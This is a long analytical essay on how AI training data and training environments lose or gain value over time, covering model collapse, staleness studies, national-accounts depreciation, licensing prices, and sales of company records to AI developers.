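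DeepMind also trained a network of the same design purely to predict the moves of strong human players. It predicted those moves better than the self-taught network did, but the self-taught network beat it within 24 hours of training. Human games were still valuable for imitating people, but no longer for winning. A program for teaching beginners would still need human games because it has to anticipate human mistakes.

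In self-play, the program searches through possible continuations before each move and usually finds a better move than the network would have chosen on its own. The network then learns to imitate the search, and the improved network makes the next search better. Neither step needs human examples, but the cycle works only because the rules determine who won. Human-made data is hardest to replace in areas without such rules, where developers have to find another source of correction.

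### Turning a model back into data

Distillation can recover some of the effect of training data that a developer does not hold, so a model can act as a dataset. This weakens the idea that data is a lasting asset and weights are a separate, disposable one, since each can carry part of the other into the next generation of models.

Repeated distillation has a known danger, which Shumailov and colleagues called model collapse. In 2024, they showed that language models deteriorate if each one trains on text from its predecessor. Suppose an unusual expression appears on one web page in a thousand. A model that reproduced the web's statistics perfectly would still have a 37% chance of never using the expression in 1,000 pages. The next model, trained on those pages, would then never see it and could not pass it on. Writing more pages reduces the risk in each generation, but these losses add up,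 and rare things disappear first. Real models also make errors, which the next model learns as if they were facts.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in the same year that developers don't normally throw away their old data. When the researchers kept the original real data and added each generation's synthetic text to it, the models did not collapse. But in a mostly theoretical analysis, Dohmatob and colleagues found that even a small share of poor synthetic data could stop a model from improving as its training set grew.

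Kim and colleagues' experiments favour the more optimistic view, at least for one generation. They trained a model of 300 million weights on 200 million tokens, had it write new text, and then trained a second model of the same size on a mixture of that text and the original tokens. The second model was much better than the first, even though the first model's text can't contain information about language that wasn't in its training data. It could improve because the first model had not used everything in that data, and the second one saw the original data as well. Following earlier theory, Kim and colleagues suggest that learning from another model's text works like a hidden ensemble, since the second model combines the patterns it finds itself with those the first one found.

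The successful mixture included the original text, as the reply to model collapse would predict. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (September 2026) likewise states that, with current methods, purely synthetic training data often does worse than a mixture that keeps some human text. Developers may therefore keep using old human text as an anchor for a long time, but this does not make any particular collection valuable, because many collections can supply the real text they need. Patel and Han did not test how well synthetic data can expand a collection, which they consider a crucial open question for pretraining.

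### Do training environments wear out?

A training environment gives a model a task and a way of scoring its attempts. It might contain the code of an old program with a feature missing, and automatic tests that check whether the model has restored it. The model produces its own examples by trying the task, so an environment replaces a collection of written solutions, just as self-play replaced human games. Developers now spend heavily on environments, whose useful life depends on how reinforcement learning works.

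In a common version of the method, training strengthens an attempt that scored above the model's average on that task and weakens one that scored below it. If a pass scores 1 and a failure scores 0, a model that passes with probability *p* has a score variance of *p*(1 − *p*). This is 0.25 when the model passes half the time and about 0.01 when it passes 99 times in 100. It is zero when the model always passes or always fails, because every attempt gets the same score and there is nothing to strengthen or weaken. A model therefore learns from an environment only while it sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails.

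By this reasoning, an environment that is used up for one model can still be useful for training another. Suppose a developer builds 1,000 programming tasks and trains a model until it passes nearly all of them. If the next model continues from the same weights, it can learn almost nothing more from the tasks. If the developer instead pretrains a new base model from scratch, that model has not trained on the tasks and may fail many of them, so they can be useful again. They become less useful for this purpose as pretraining improves, since each new base model is likely to pass more of them before any reinforcement learning begins.

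Self-play avoids this problem in games because the opponent improves along with the learner, which keeps the chance of winning near one half. A fixed set of programming tasks doesn't adjust in this way, but its owner can sometimes make it harder, for instance by removing more of the program. Doing so is probably much cheaper than building a new environment, so the underlying software could stay useful longer than any single task.

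Old text also affects how useful a reinforcement learning environment is. Beren considers the recent success of reinforcement learning partly a data breakthrough, because pretrained models had become good enough to earn some reward at the start. A 2025 model could learn a lot from an environment where a 2020 model learned nothing because every attempt failed. The web text used to pretrain the later model made the environment more useful, which is the opposite of what happened with human Go games.

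Environments can also go out of date before a model solves them. Forethought's essay describes companies that build them from existing software, so the model learns to reproduce what people have already made. Forethought argues that if AI systems invent better programming languages and ways of organising research, environments based on today's practice will be less useful, and so will the millions of tutorials and code files that explain it. Once models do better work than the people who wrote the original software, developers would have to build harder tasks from scratch. Forethought expects this to be slower than drawing on human work but still possible, because setting a hard problem and checking the answer is easier than solving it.

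## How fast does a dataset lose its value?

Ordinary datasets, like training environments, lose value when models have already learned what they teach or when the world changes. They can also lose value when rivals get the same data, and test questions lose value when they leak into training text. These losses happen at very different speeds, so no single rate of decline fits all data.

### Why data loses value

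Medical training data can become outdated as new evidence changes the accepted answers. *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026) tested eight large language models on medical questions whose answers had changed in this way. The models often gave the outdated answer because their pretraining text was full of older literature. The old articles are still accurate records of what doctors once believed, so they would be useful for training a model to answer questions about the history of medicine.

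When a dataset loses value because models have already learned the skill it teaches, its age matters little. A correct page of algebra, old or new, adds almost nothing once thousands of others teach the same thing. Rivals who obtain a dataset reduce only the money it earns, as happened to the chemistry publisher whose problems appeared online.

Test data loses value when it leaks into training data. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions and a model can work out 60% of them. If the model has memorised 200 of the questions and their answers from its training text, it will get those 200 right plus 480 of the other 800, for a score of 68%. The score overstates the model's ability by eight points, and the test's owner has to write new questions.

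### How quickly text goes stale

*A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre, Yauney and colleagues, 2023) reports some of the early measurements of how pretraining text loses value. The researchers trained four models of 1.5 billion weights on web text collected up to 2013, 2016, 2019 and 2022, then fine-tuned each one on five tasks from news, Twitter and science. Each year between the pretraining text and the test material lowered performance by an average of 0.41 points, and fine-tuning on examples from the same year as the test did not remove the loss. Each year between the fine-tuning examples and the test lowered performance by 2.84 points, about seven times as much. The small, specialised datasets used late in training therefore seem to age much faster than general pretraining text.

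Performance fell whether the pretraining text was older or newer than the test, though it fell faster when the text was older. The 2022 model, for example, did worse than older models on tests from the Obama years. A model with 20 million weights lost only 0.08 points per year of mismatch between its pretraining text and the test. Longpre and colleagues suggest that a model this small cannot pick up subtle differences between periods. If so, experiments with small proxy models would underestimate how fast text goes stale for a large one.

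Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, ran a more detailed version of the experiment. They took three filtered versions of Common Crawl, the longest covering 2013 to 2025, and trained a separate model of 411 million weights on each year's text. They measured staleness as excess loss,

Δ*L*(*s*, *t*) = *L*(*s*, *t*) − *L*(*t*, *t*),

where *L*(*s*, *t*) is the loss of a model trained on text from year *s* and tested on text from year *t*. Subtracting *L*(*t*, *t*) corrects for the fact that some years' text is harder to predict. Excess loss rose smoothly as the years grew further apart, and it rose faster when old text had to predict newer text. Developers are always in that position, since they train on the past and release models into the future.

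Some of the change came from how Common Crawl collects pages. It widened its coverage in 2017, which doubled or tripled the number of websites in the three datasets, and the mix of topics changed more that year than in any other. An old crawl can therefore look out of date partly because Common Crawl was collecting from different sites then.

Thomas and colleagues also compared training on all the text up to a given date with training on only the last five years. The five-year window usually predicted the next year's web pages and medical abstracts better, but it had no clear advantage on arXiv papers. They advise developers to sample older text less often but not to discard it. Recent data also helped when expert labels were scarce. They fine-tuned an eight-billion-parameter Llama model to identify the type of flaw behind software vulnerabilities, using a fixed number of labelled examples.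 Accuracy on the next year's cases averaged 2.63 points higher when all the examples came from the latest year than when they were spread over every earlier year.

Test scores also lose predictive value over time, even when the questions have not leaked. Across 19 open models and 12 sets of dated questions, a model's score on the latest year's questions predicted its next score with about a third less error than the average of all its past scores did.

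Newer pretraining text does not always keep a model accurate on newer data. *A Systematic Analysis on the Temporal Generalization of Language Models* (2024) reports that models lost accuracy on later social media posts whether or not their pretraining text covered the later period. In both cases, the labelled examples used for fine-tuning were older than the test posts, which fits the finding that stale fine-tuning data reduces accuracy more than stale pretraining data does.

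A dataset's subject affects its value at least as much as its age does. Li, Armandpour and colleagues (*TiC-LM*, 2025) pretrained a model with three billion weights on the Common Crawl release of May 2013, then updated it with each of the 113 later releases up to July 2024. Every update used the same number of tokens. In one version, all the tokens came from the latest release, and in another, half came from older releases. A third version drew equally from every release so far, so less than 1% of the final update was new text.

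The table gives each version's average error on material from its own date, relative to a model trained on all the releases at once. The error measure is log-perplexity, which is closely related to loss, and lower is better.

| Test material | Only new text | Half old text | Equal shares of every release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics questions on Stack Exchange | 0.030 | −0.008 | −0.025 |
| Documentation for NumPy | 0.070 | 0.038 | 0.038 |
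| Programming questions on Stack Overflow | 0.045 | 0.065 | 0.087 |
| Documentation for PyTorch | −0.002 | 0.032 | 0.119 |

Old text helped with mathematics and with NumPy, a numerical programming library that Li and colleagues date to 1995. It hurt with PyTorch, a machine-learning library from 2016 that is absent from earlier crawls. Old text can do harm even when it is accurate, because with a fixed number of tokens each old page takes the place of a new one. A developer with more compute might therefore be able to keep the old text with little harm to performance.

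### When old data makes a model worse

Valavi, Hestness and colleagues (2020), in *Time and the Value of Data*, a working paper revised in 2022, argue that adding old data can make a model less accurate, although managers often assume that more data always makes it more accurate. They value a dataset by its equivalent size, the amount of current data that would train an equally accurate model. They sorted Reddit text by month and trained a version of GPT-2 on each month's text. After roughly seven years, 100 megabytes of text was worth about as much as 50 megabytes of current text.

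It is tempting to read this as a half-life of seven years, but Valavi and colleagues prove that the share of value lost depends on the dataset's size as well as its age. A simple case shows why. Suppose a phone keyboard has to estimate how often people choose one spelling of a word over another. In old messages the share was 50%, and today it is 55%. An estimate from *n* old messages has an expected squared error of *b*² + σ²/*n*, where *b* is the change in the share (0.05) and σ² is the variance of a single choice (about 0.25). An estimate from *m* current messages has an error of only σ²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the equivalent size,

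*m* = 1 / (1/*n* + *b*²/σ²).

By this formula, 100 old messages are worth 50 current ones, 1,000 are worth 91, and no number is worth more than 100. A larger archive reduces random error but not the error caused by the change in people's habits, so larger archives lose a larger share of their value. A rival with 200 current messages would make better estimates than a company with a billion old ones.

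Whether adding old data helps or hurts can depend on how much current data a company has. If the company has 1,000 current messages, adding 9,000 old ones raises its typical error from about 1.6 percentage points to about 4.5. If it has only 20 current messages, adding 100 old ones lowers the typical error from about 11 points to 6. Valavi and colleagues therefore advise small firms to build up a stock of data, and growing firms to drop the least relevant data and concentrate on collecting new data. They think this may explain why an earlier study found little evidence that old search records improve a search engine's results.

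The keyboard example exaggerates the danger of old text for large language models because, in it, every message is interchangeable. A language model also uses the surrounding text, so it can learn that passages about fax machines follow different patterns from passages about phones. Old text should therefore do less harm to a language model, and Li and colleagues' mathematics results show that it can clearly help.

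### How old data gains value

Text written before the spread of chatbots contains almost none of their output. Thomas and colleagues ran an AI-text detector on two of their datasets and found that its estimates were flat until ChatGPT came out in November 2022, then rose sharply. The frequency of phrases associated with chatbots, such as "rich tapestry", followed the same pattern. Detectors sometimes misjudge individual pages, but a sudden rise in both measures at that date is hard to explain without an increase in chatbot text.

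Nobody can produce more text from before 2022, and developers may want it as a source of human writing to prevent model collapse. But an owner can charge only for text that is missing from Common Crawl's free copies, such as a private archive of letters or technical reports.

Old text is now also used to train models that are meant to contain no information from after a certain date, so later text would spoil their datasets. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which introduces a collection of 3.1 billion words of Polish from before 1918, lists several such projects. One is ChronoGPT, a series of yearly models from 1999 to 2024, each trained only on text available by its date. Researchers can use these models to test a forecasting method on past events without the risk that the outcome was in the training data. Another, TypewriterLM, was trained on 54 billion tokens of English from before 1913.

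Websites have also begun to refuse crawlers, so an old crawl may contain pages that a developer could not collect today. Site owners usually do this in robots.txt, a file listing the crawlers they want to keep out. Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024), in *Consent in Crisis*, audited 14,000 web domains that supplied text to three public datasets, C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma. They used archived robots.txt files to track each site's rules from 2016 to April 2024.

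| Share of text from sites that fully block at least one AI-related crawler | Around mid-2023 | April 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| All text in the three datasets | about 1% | 5–7% |
| Text from the largest sources | under 3% | 20–33% |
| News text from the largest sources | 3% | nearly 45% |

These percentages refer to text already in the datasets, so they roughly measure how much of it a rule-abiding crawler could not collect again. They overstate the problem for some collectors, because a site counts as restricted if it blocks any one of the organisations studied. Sites with 25.9% of the text from C4's largest sources blocked OpenAI's crawlers, but sites with only 13.3% blocked Common Crawl's and sites with 4.1% blocked Meta's. Crawlers can also ignore the file, because it is not legally enforceable. The audit projected that sites with another 7–11% of the text from the largest sources would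 impose full blocks by April 2025, but it extrapolated from a period of unusually fast growth.

News is the most restricted category, and it ages quickly. In the 2023 experiment by Longpre and colleagues, a one-year gap between the pretraining text and the test data lowered performance by 0.59 and 0.73 points on the two news tasks, compared with 0.23 to 0.28 on the other tasks. An old crawl might contain a newspaper's site as it was in 2019, but a developer who wants this year's articles has to get permission from the publisher.

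### How national accountants treat data

Statisticians also need a rate of decline to decide how much of a country's past spending on data still counts as wealth. The 2025 edition of the System of National Accounts, the international standard for measures such as GDP, treats data as a produced asset, meaning something that people make and then use in production for more than a year. Under these rules, data depreciates because it becomes obsolete.

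Statisticians value the data that organisations make for themselves at what it cost to produce, mainly wages plus a markup. A dataset that was cheap to collect, such as a web crawl, therefore gets a low value no matter how much it improves a model. The usual way to calculate the total stock is

*K*(*t*) = (1 − *d*) × *K*(*t* − 1) + *I*(*t*),

where *K*(*t*) is the value of the stock at the end of year *t*, *I*(*t*) is that year's spending on new data, and *d* is the share of value lost each year. The choice of *d* depends on the service life, the number of years for which data is expected to be useful.

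Estimates of data's useful life vary widely. The task team that prepared the 2025 rules expected it to be "quite short" in its guidance note *Recording of data in the National Accounts*, partly because organisations stop using much of their data within a year. Statistics Canada's *The value of data in Canada* (2019) assumed 25 years, on the reasoning that much data describes behaviour and should keep its value for about a generation, but it called the assumption "quite tentative".

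The current default life for a data asset is five years, set in the *Handbook on measuring data in the System of National Accounts*, which was written for ISWGNA, the group of international organisations that maintains the standard. Five years was chosen mostly for consistency with assets such as software, because there is little direct evidence. The handbook reports that countries' preliminary estimates have used three years in Australia, two or five in Germany, five in the United States and seven in Canada. The Canadian figure suggests that Canada has given up the 25-year assumption.

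A Japanese survey asked workers how long their employers used the data they produced. The average was 3.63 years for all data and 7.05 years for data in use for more than a year, but 13.5% of respondents said that most of their data stayed in use for 15 years or longer. Public training datasets show a similar pattern, in which most get little use and a few stay in use for decades.

Under straight-line depreciation, a dataset loses the same dollar amount every year, while under geometric depreciation it loses the same share of its remaining value. The stock formula describes geometric depreciation, which Statistics Canada also used. A common rule sets the annual share, *d*, at two divided by the service life in years, so *d* is 8% for a 25-year life and 40% for a five-year life.

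| Value after five years | 25-year life | 5-year life |
|---|---|---|
| Straight-line | $80 million | $0 |
| Geometric | $66 million | $8 million |

The assumed life of data matters more than the depreciation method, as Germany's statistical office also found when it tested several combinations of the two. In Statistics Canada's lower estimates for 2018, data made up about a third of investment in data, databases and data science but two thirds of the accumulated stock, largely because databases and data science were assumed to last only five and six years. If data had been given a five-year life, with an annual depreciation rate of two divided by that life, Canada's stock of data would have been valued at roughly $23 billion instead of $105 billion.

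Accountants also have trouble with data that gains value. Statistics Canada gives the example of a firm that lists its stored customer records at $5 million on its balance sheet. Another company then develops a shopping app that needs them and pays $200 million. The firm produced no new data, so the formula would not include the increase unless statisticians added a separate revaluation. Spending to add new observations to an existing dataset is simpler to record, because the 2025 rules treat it as new investment. An archive that grows every month, like the Protein Data Bank, would therefore keep adding to its recorded value even as its older entries depreciated.

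These service lives cover every kind of business data, including sales records and customer files, so they are weak evidence about how long training data lasts. Under the standard, the cost of a reusable training dataset counts as a data asset, separate from the AI program. If a developer assembles data solely as a step in making one program and cannot use it again, the cost may count as part of the program instead. Expert answers written to correct one model's mistakes might fall into this group, and their recorded value would then decline along with the model's. ISWGNA says more research is needed on how much AI depends on each kind of data.

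Investors generally cannot learn from a company's balance sheet how much its data is worth or how quickly that value is falling. International accounting standards do not yet recognise data as an asset, according to ISWGNA, and Statistics Canada found that very few firms put it on their balance sheets. When one firm buys another, the value of the acquired firm's data may be included in goodwill, the part of the price that exceeds the value of the assets listed separately.

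## What do buyers of training data pay for?

Balance sheets give little idea of what data is worth, but a publisher and an AI developer must agree on a price when they sign a licence. That price is only a rough guide to how much the data improves a model, because part of it may pay for future articles or a promise not to sue.

### Why owners hold data back

Jones and Tonetti, the economists who contrasted data with a kilogram of rice, describe a firm's output roughly as

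*Y* = *D*ᵃ*L*,

where *L* is the firm's labour, *D* is the data it can use, and *a* is a small positive number that sets how much data matters. If *a* is 0.06, a firm that gets access to twice as much data produces about 4% more with the same staff. Data is nonrival, so every firm could have this gain at once. But a firm that sells its data makes it more likely that a rival will replace it, so firms tend to hoard data even when wider use would benefit everyone. Jones and Tonetti find that giving consumers the rights to their own data would come close to the ideal outcome, because consumers would sell to many firms and weigh the sales only against their privacy.

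Publishers have a similar fear about AI developers. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (Jurcys and Fenwick, 2026) describes the lawsuit the New York Times filed against OpenAI in 2023. The newspaper argued that AI summaries of its articles would let readers skip the originals.

*A Growth Model of the Data Economy* (Farboodi and Veldkamp, 2021) treats data as an asset that firms accumulate as a by-product of doing business. A firm with more customers collects more records, which improve its predictions and products and so attract more customers. But the world changes, so old records become less accurate. Larger stocks of data lose a larger share of their value, by much the same formula as in the phone keyboard example, so a firm that already has a lot of data must continue collecting to maintain the value of its stock. A buyer in that position would pay for a steady supply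 of new data but very little for an archive.

Both models are about business records, such as those from self-driving cars, and both are older than the market in text for language models.

### Paying before looking

Oderinwale and Kazlauskas compare the sale of data to the market for used cars, where sellers know more than buyers. Suppose two companies offer archives of staff messages that a developer can't tell apart. One is worth $1 million to the developer and the other nothing, so the developer will pay at most $500,000 for either. If the owner of the good archive won't sell for less than $600,000, perhaps because of the cost of removing personal details, only the worthless archive is left on the market, and a developer who realizes this will offer nothing.

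A buyer who reads a whole archive before paying for it already has the data, and inspection can't settle whether the seller has the right to sell it. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas think these two problems explain why brokers have become so important and why companies negotiate most deals one at a time.

Jia, Oala and colleagues (2026), in *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators*, propose a sandbox in which small models train on samples of the data to predict what the full dataset would add to a large model. The proxy experiments by Khaddaj and colleagues suggest that this would work better for choosing between two archives than for deciding how much to offer for one.

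### Sample prices

Oderinwale and Kazlauskas, in the August 2026 revision of their paper, mapped 78 deals made between 2020 and 2025 and identified five pricing mechanisms:

1. a price per unit, such as a book or a minute of video
2. a fee for access to a whole collection, usually for a limited time
3. payment for a service, such as labelling data the buyer already has
4. a commission to create new data
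5. free public collections, such as Common Crawl and the Protein Data Bank

They also describe platforms that give users a free service in exchange for rights to what users write, which could easily count as a sixth.

| Seller and buyer | Data | Reported price |
|---|---|---|
| News Corp to OpenAI, 2024 | New and past journalism | Over $250 million over five years, partly in OpenAI credits |
| Reddit to Google, 2024 | A continuing feed of users' posts | About $60 million a year |
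| New York Times to Amazon, 2025 | News, recipes and sport | $20–25 million a year |
| HarperCollins to Microsoft, 2024 | Non-fiction books | $5,000 a title, half of it for the author |
| Video makers to OpenAI and Meta, 2025 | Unpublished footage | $1–4 a minute |
| Freepik to unnamed AI firms, 2024 | About 200 million stock images | 2–4 cents an image |

Developers could not afford any of these prices for general web text. A book of 80,000 words is about 107,000 tokens. At $5,000 per book, the 15 trillion tokens that Meta used for Llama 3 would have cost about $700 billion. Developers can pay that much per word only for small collections that they expect to add something the free web lacks.

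Few prices are public. Jia and colleagues collected 73 deals and found prices for only 16, totalling $677.3 million. The News Corp licence alone is worth more than a third of that. Jurcys and Fenwick put the number of licensing deals at about 280 by April 2026, so most prices are probably unknown. Large sellers are also overrepresented among the known prices, since some come from listed companies' financial filings.

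### What a price could reveal about durability

If one dataset had both a yearly fee and a one-off price, the two together would show how quickly the buyer expected it to lose value. Let *F* be what the data is worth to the buyer in the first year, *r* the yearly return the buyer could earn on other investments, and *d* the share of the data's value that disappears each year. Adding up the discounted value of every future year gives a one-off price of

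*P* = *F* / (*r* + *d*).

Suppose an archive is worth $20 million in its first year and the buyer could earn 10% a year elsewhere. If the data lost 40% of its value each year, the rate that matches the accountants' default life of five years, the buyer should pay up to $40 million to own it permanently. If it lost only 8% a year, which matches a 25-year life, the buyer should pay up to $111 million. A one-off price of $50 million would imply a loss of 30% a year.

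None of the 24 major deals that Oderinwale and Kazlauskas list has both numbers. Most of the large licences also cover an archive and new material under one fee. The Reddit deal is mainly for new material, since Google pays for continuing access to what users post.

A fixed-term licence does not show that the data goes stale. The term may be short because the buyer expects to lose interest. But a seller who is confident that the archive will still be useful also has a reason to prefer a short term, since a developer who pretrains a new model after the licence ends may need to pay for permission again. Renewals would be better evidence, because a developer who paid about the same again for an archive with nothing added would show that its value had lasted. OpenAI's licence for News Corp content runs until 2029 and Meta signed its first group of publishers only in December 2025, so it will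 be some time before these deals provide that evidence.

Oderinwale and Kazlauskas list News Corp's deal with OpenAI as exclusive and say that exclusivity raises the price. But in March 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that Meta had signed a three-year licence with News Corp worth up to $50 million a year (Davies 2026, *Condé Nast strikes AI licensing deal with Meta*), so any exclusivity in the OpenAI deal must have been limited. OpenAI's licence also works out at about $50 million a year, so Meta seems to have agreed to pay about as much as OpenAI did. This suggests that neither was paying mainly to keep the journalism from rivals. The two deals also show that a nonrival asset can earn money more than once, but they don't show how long the archive will stay useful.

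### From training to live answers

Publishers increasingly sell articles for chatbots to look up when answering questions, rather than for training. When a user asks about today's news, the chatbot can write an answer from current articles without any change to the model's weights. An article sold for this purpose is valuable mostly while it is fresh.

Rob Kelly, a former manager of content licensing at a magazine company, keeps a list of 99 AI licensing deals. In The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026), he estimates that the vast majority of deals announced in 2024 included training, and that training is now the emphasis in roughly 40–50%. A deal can include training without emphasising it, so part of the apparent decline may come from the change in wording. A decline is still plausible, and it fits the finding that news text ages faster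 than most other text. Kelly does not think the market for training data is finished.

Davies reports that Condé Nast, which publishes Vogue and The New Yorker, has signed a multi-year deal with Meta. She cites two people familiar with an internal meeting where the company's former chief executive disclosed the deal. Meta's publisher partners have revealed little about their terms, though a People Inc. executive described its agreement as an "all-you-can-eat flat access deal". Meta's AI assistant Muse is expanding into new countries, where users ask about local news and shopping, and a publishing consultant told Davies that lifestyle journalism could support the shopping features. This suggests Meta is paying for material to use in live answers, but a flat fee for access could also cover training, and nobody outside the companies can tell how much of the money is for each.

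People Inc., then called Dotdash Meredith, licensed its magazines to OpenAI in 2024 for at least $16 million a year. Like News Corp, it has now sold access at least twice.

Buyers may also pay partly for legal safety. Four of the 73 deals listed by Jia and colleagues are connected to litigation, and Kelly discusses whether AI companies pay mainly to avoid lawsuits. American courts have not settled whether developers need a licence at all. *Market Design for AI* (Dai, Farboodi and colleagues, 2026) describes two rulings. One judge ruled in 2025 that Anthropic's training on books it had bought was fair use but that its use of pirated copies was not. Another ruled in Meta's favour over pirated books but stressed that better evidence might have changed the result. A developer who can legally train on a book after buying one copy has little reason to pay $5,000 for the same text. If higher courts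 side with developers, the price of text could fall sharply even though the text would be just as useful.

### Company files for sale

One-off sales are closer to buying a fixed stock of data. Spirit Airlines stopped flying in May 2026, and in August Google won an auction for its internal records with a $10 million bid. A bankruptcy judge approved the sale in November (Smalley, 2026, *Judge signs off on sale of Spirit Airlines' data to Google*). The records include about 100 million emails and half a billion Microsoft Teams messages, so Google paid less than two cents a message. Google has agreed to leave out health data, disciplinary records and identification documents, and to remove identifying details from the rest.

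The messages are useful because of how they connect. For example, a support ticket might record that an employee can't log in, a chat might show engineers working out why, and a code change might contain the fix. Together they show a model how people solved the problem, which public web pages rarely do. Airways Magazine's *Judge Approves Google's US$10 Million Purchase of Spirit Airlines Data* notes that the process for removing personal details is meant to preserve the links between the remaining records. Careless removal could leave Google with 600 million unconnected messages.

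Smaller companies are selling records too. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports Rise of Startup Data Sales to AI Labs* (2026) describes a founder who closed his cryptocurrency start-up and received about $25,000 for its code, with perhaps another $15,000 to come for its documents and chats. According to 财联社's *报价30万美元！AI开始“吃”倒闭公司的聊天记录了* (2026), a Chinese news report, the data company Mercor offered up to $300,000 for the records of Warmly, a start-up about to be acquired, but Warmly's founder refused. The same report puts the value of deals handled by Protege, a data broker, at $100 million or more so far in 2026, up from about $30 million in the same period of 2025.

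Brokers are also approaching companies that are still in business. In pitches that WIRED reviewed, brokers offered one-time fees of $350,000 to $1.8 million for emails, documents, chat messages and support tickets, according to Newsroom America's *WIRED Reports Data Brokers Pitching Corporate Files to AI Labs* (2026). They also claimed that AI labs had spent more than $45 billion on private data. That figure looks far too high. Sevilla and colleagues estimated that OpenAI spent about $1 billion on data in 2025, and brokers benefit from making the market sound large.

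A buyer who pays a one-time fee takes on all the risk that the data will go out of date. Google can reuse Spirit's records for every future model, so paying up front suggests that it expects to use them more than once. But $10 million is a tiny sum for Google, which might have paid it for a single experiment. MIT Technology Review noted that no company has published tests comparing training on real company records with the alternatives, so the prices mostly reflect what buyers hope the data will do.

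New laws may restrict the supply of training data. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Politicians Scrambling to Ban Companies From Training AI on Your Work Emails* that a bill in Washington State would ban companies from selling workplace records, even after removing personal details. Its sponsor says employers can now treat workers' messages "essentially like scrap metal".

### Data made to order

Developers who cannot find the data they need pay people to create it. Mercor recruits lawyers, doctors, programmers and other specialists to write examples and judge models' answers. Its annualized revenue was about $450 million in September 2025. According to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information, Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, and its annualized revenue in June was $2 billion. About 91% of the half-year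 revenue came from developers of general-purpose models. In November 2026 Mercor raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion.

This growth in revenue doesn't show whether expert data lasts. Developers might keep buying more because each batch loses its value quickly, since models soon learn what it teaches. Or they might be moving into new fields, with medical examples bought last year still in use beside legal examples bought this year. A developer could find out by checking how much of its expert data from 2024 is still in the training mix and whether removing it makes the next model worse.

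Mercor's chief executive offers a third account in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026), arguing that demand for specialised knowledge grows as models become more capable. He is announcing his own company's fundraising, so he is not neutral, but the argument has some merit. A model that already passes school examinations gains nothing from more school-level answers, and filling its remaining gaps takes scarcer and more expensive people. The same reasoning implies that last year's answers become obsolete, so a company that sells new answers would benefit at the expense of anyone hoping to keep earning from an old collection.

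Mercor expects less than a third of its revenue to come from model developers by 2030, and much of the rest to come from ordinary companies that adapt models to their own work. It depends on a few large customers. Meta paused its work with Mercor after a security breach in March 2026 and had not resumed it by July.

Developers also commission training environments. The Information reported in September 2025 that leaders at Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on them over the following year. In July 2026 Mercor bought Deeptune, a start-up backed by Mercor's chief executive that builds environments (Dina, 2026, *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*). The purchase protects Mercor if automatic scoring replaces some of the human judgements it sells.

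Surge AI, a rival of Mercor, buys real companies' records to build environments in which AI agents practise office work. An archive of support tickets, like the software behind programming tasks, might therefore stay useful for longer than any one environment made from it.

### Who gets paid

Experts who create data to order get paid, and about two thirds of Mercor's revenue goes to its contractors. But people who made existing text and images usually get nothing when their work is licensed. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas list 24 major deals and count only 7 that pay the original creators. Jia and colleagues found that 6 of the 73 deals they examined mention sharing revenue with creators.

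The count of 7 in 24 somewhat overstates the problem. The other 17 include Salesforce's purchase of a software company, a free web crawl that nobody sold, and Shutterstock licences that pay photographers through a royalty fund. Some of the others involve journalists, whose employers had already paid them to write the articles. At the French newspaper Le Monde, a union also won journalists a quarter of the paper's AI revenue. Reddit's users, by contrast, are volunteers, and they received none of the $203 million in data licences that Reddit had agreed by early 2024.

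Kandpal and Raffel (2025) argue in *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data* that the creators of training data are owed far more. They estimated what it would have cost to pay people to write the training data from scratch for 64 language models released between 2016 and 2024. Even at very low wages, the writing would have cost 10 to 1,000 times as much as training the models. As a rough example, Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens are about 11 trillion words, which would take someone writing 30 words a minute over six billion hours. At $4 an hour, that would cost about $25 billion, well above OpenAI's research and development budget for 2025.

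The $25 billion figure is a good estimate of how much human work the models depend on, but a poor guide to what the text would sell for. Most of the writers were working for other readers and would have written the same words without language models. Many developers can also use the same text. If 100 of them shared the $25 billion, each would owe $250 million. A dataset that stayed useful for ten years would spread the cost even further, so the longer data lasts, the weaker the claim that paying for it would be ruinous.

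The opposite argument is that common data is worth almost nothing. One more page is of little use to a developer that already has a trillion, and free collections such as Common Crawl limit what anyone can charge for a substitute. Jurcys and Fenwick, who propose that AI agents negotiate on behalf of creators, list this "marginal value problem" among the objections they expect.

With the old learner, losing either of the near-duplicate sources A and B lowered the model's score by 4 points, but losing both lowered it by 54. If the two owners negotiate separately, each can ask for at most what 4 points are worth to the developer, and competition between them may push the price lower. If they negotiate together, they can ask for up to the value of 54 points. The price of common text is therefore low partly because its owners bargain separately, so the low price does not show that the text as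 a whole has little value. But joint bargaining fails if a free copy of the same text exists, and an alliance that controlled most of the text in a language could overcharge developers, just as a powerful developer can underpay writers.

Dai and colleagues study that last possibility with a mathematical model of one powerful AI company buying from many creators. For a simple example of the basic mechanism, suppose each unit of quality in a creator's work is worth $1 to the company, and producing *q* units costs the creator *q*²/2 dollars. Their combined gain is largest at one unit. If the company offers a price *p* per unit, the creator will produce *p* units and the company will earn (1 − *p*)*p*, which is highest at a price of 50 cents. The creator then produces only half a unit, even with full legal rights over the work.

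In their full model, the company prefers representative data, so it underpays the most original creators by the largest margin. They also predict that as models improve over time, creators will rely on them more and their work will become more alike. The next model will then have less to learn from, even if the company keeps buying new human work.

The market for commissioned data does not fit the first prediction well, since developers pay specialists more as their knowledge becomes rarer. But expert answers and original novels are different goods, and a developer who wants a correct diagnosis may have little use for an unusual style. The assumption of a single powerful buyer also needs qualifying. OpenAI was the buyer in 24 of the 73 deals that Jia and colleagues collected, a large share but not a monopoly, and Google had to outbid Mercor for Spirit's records.

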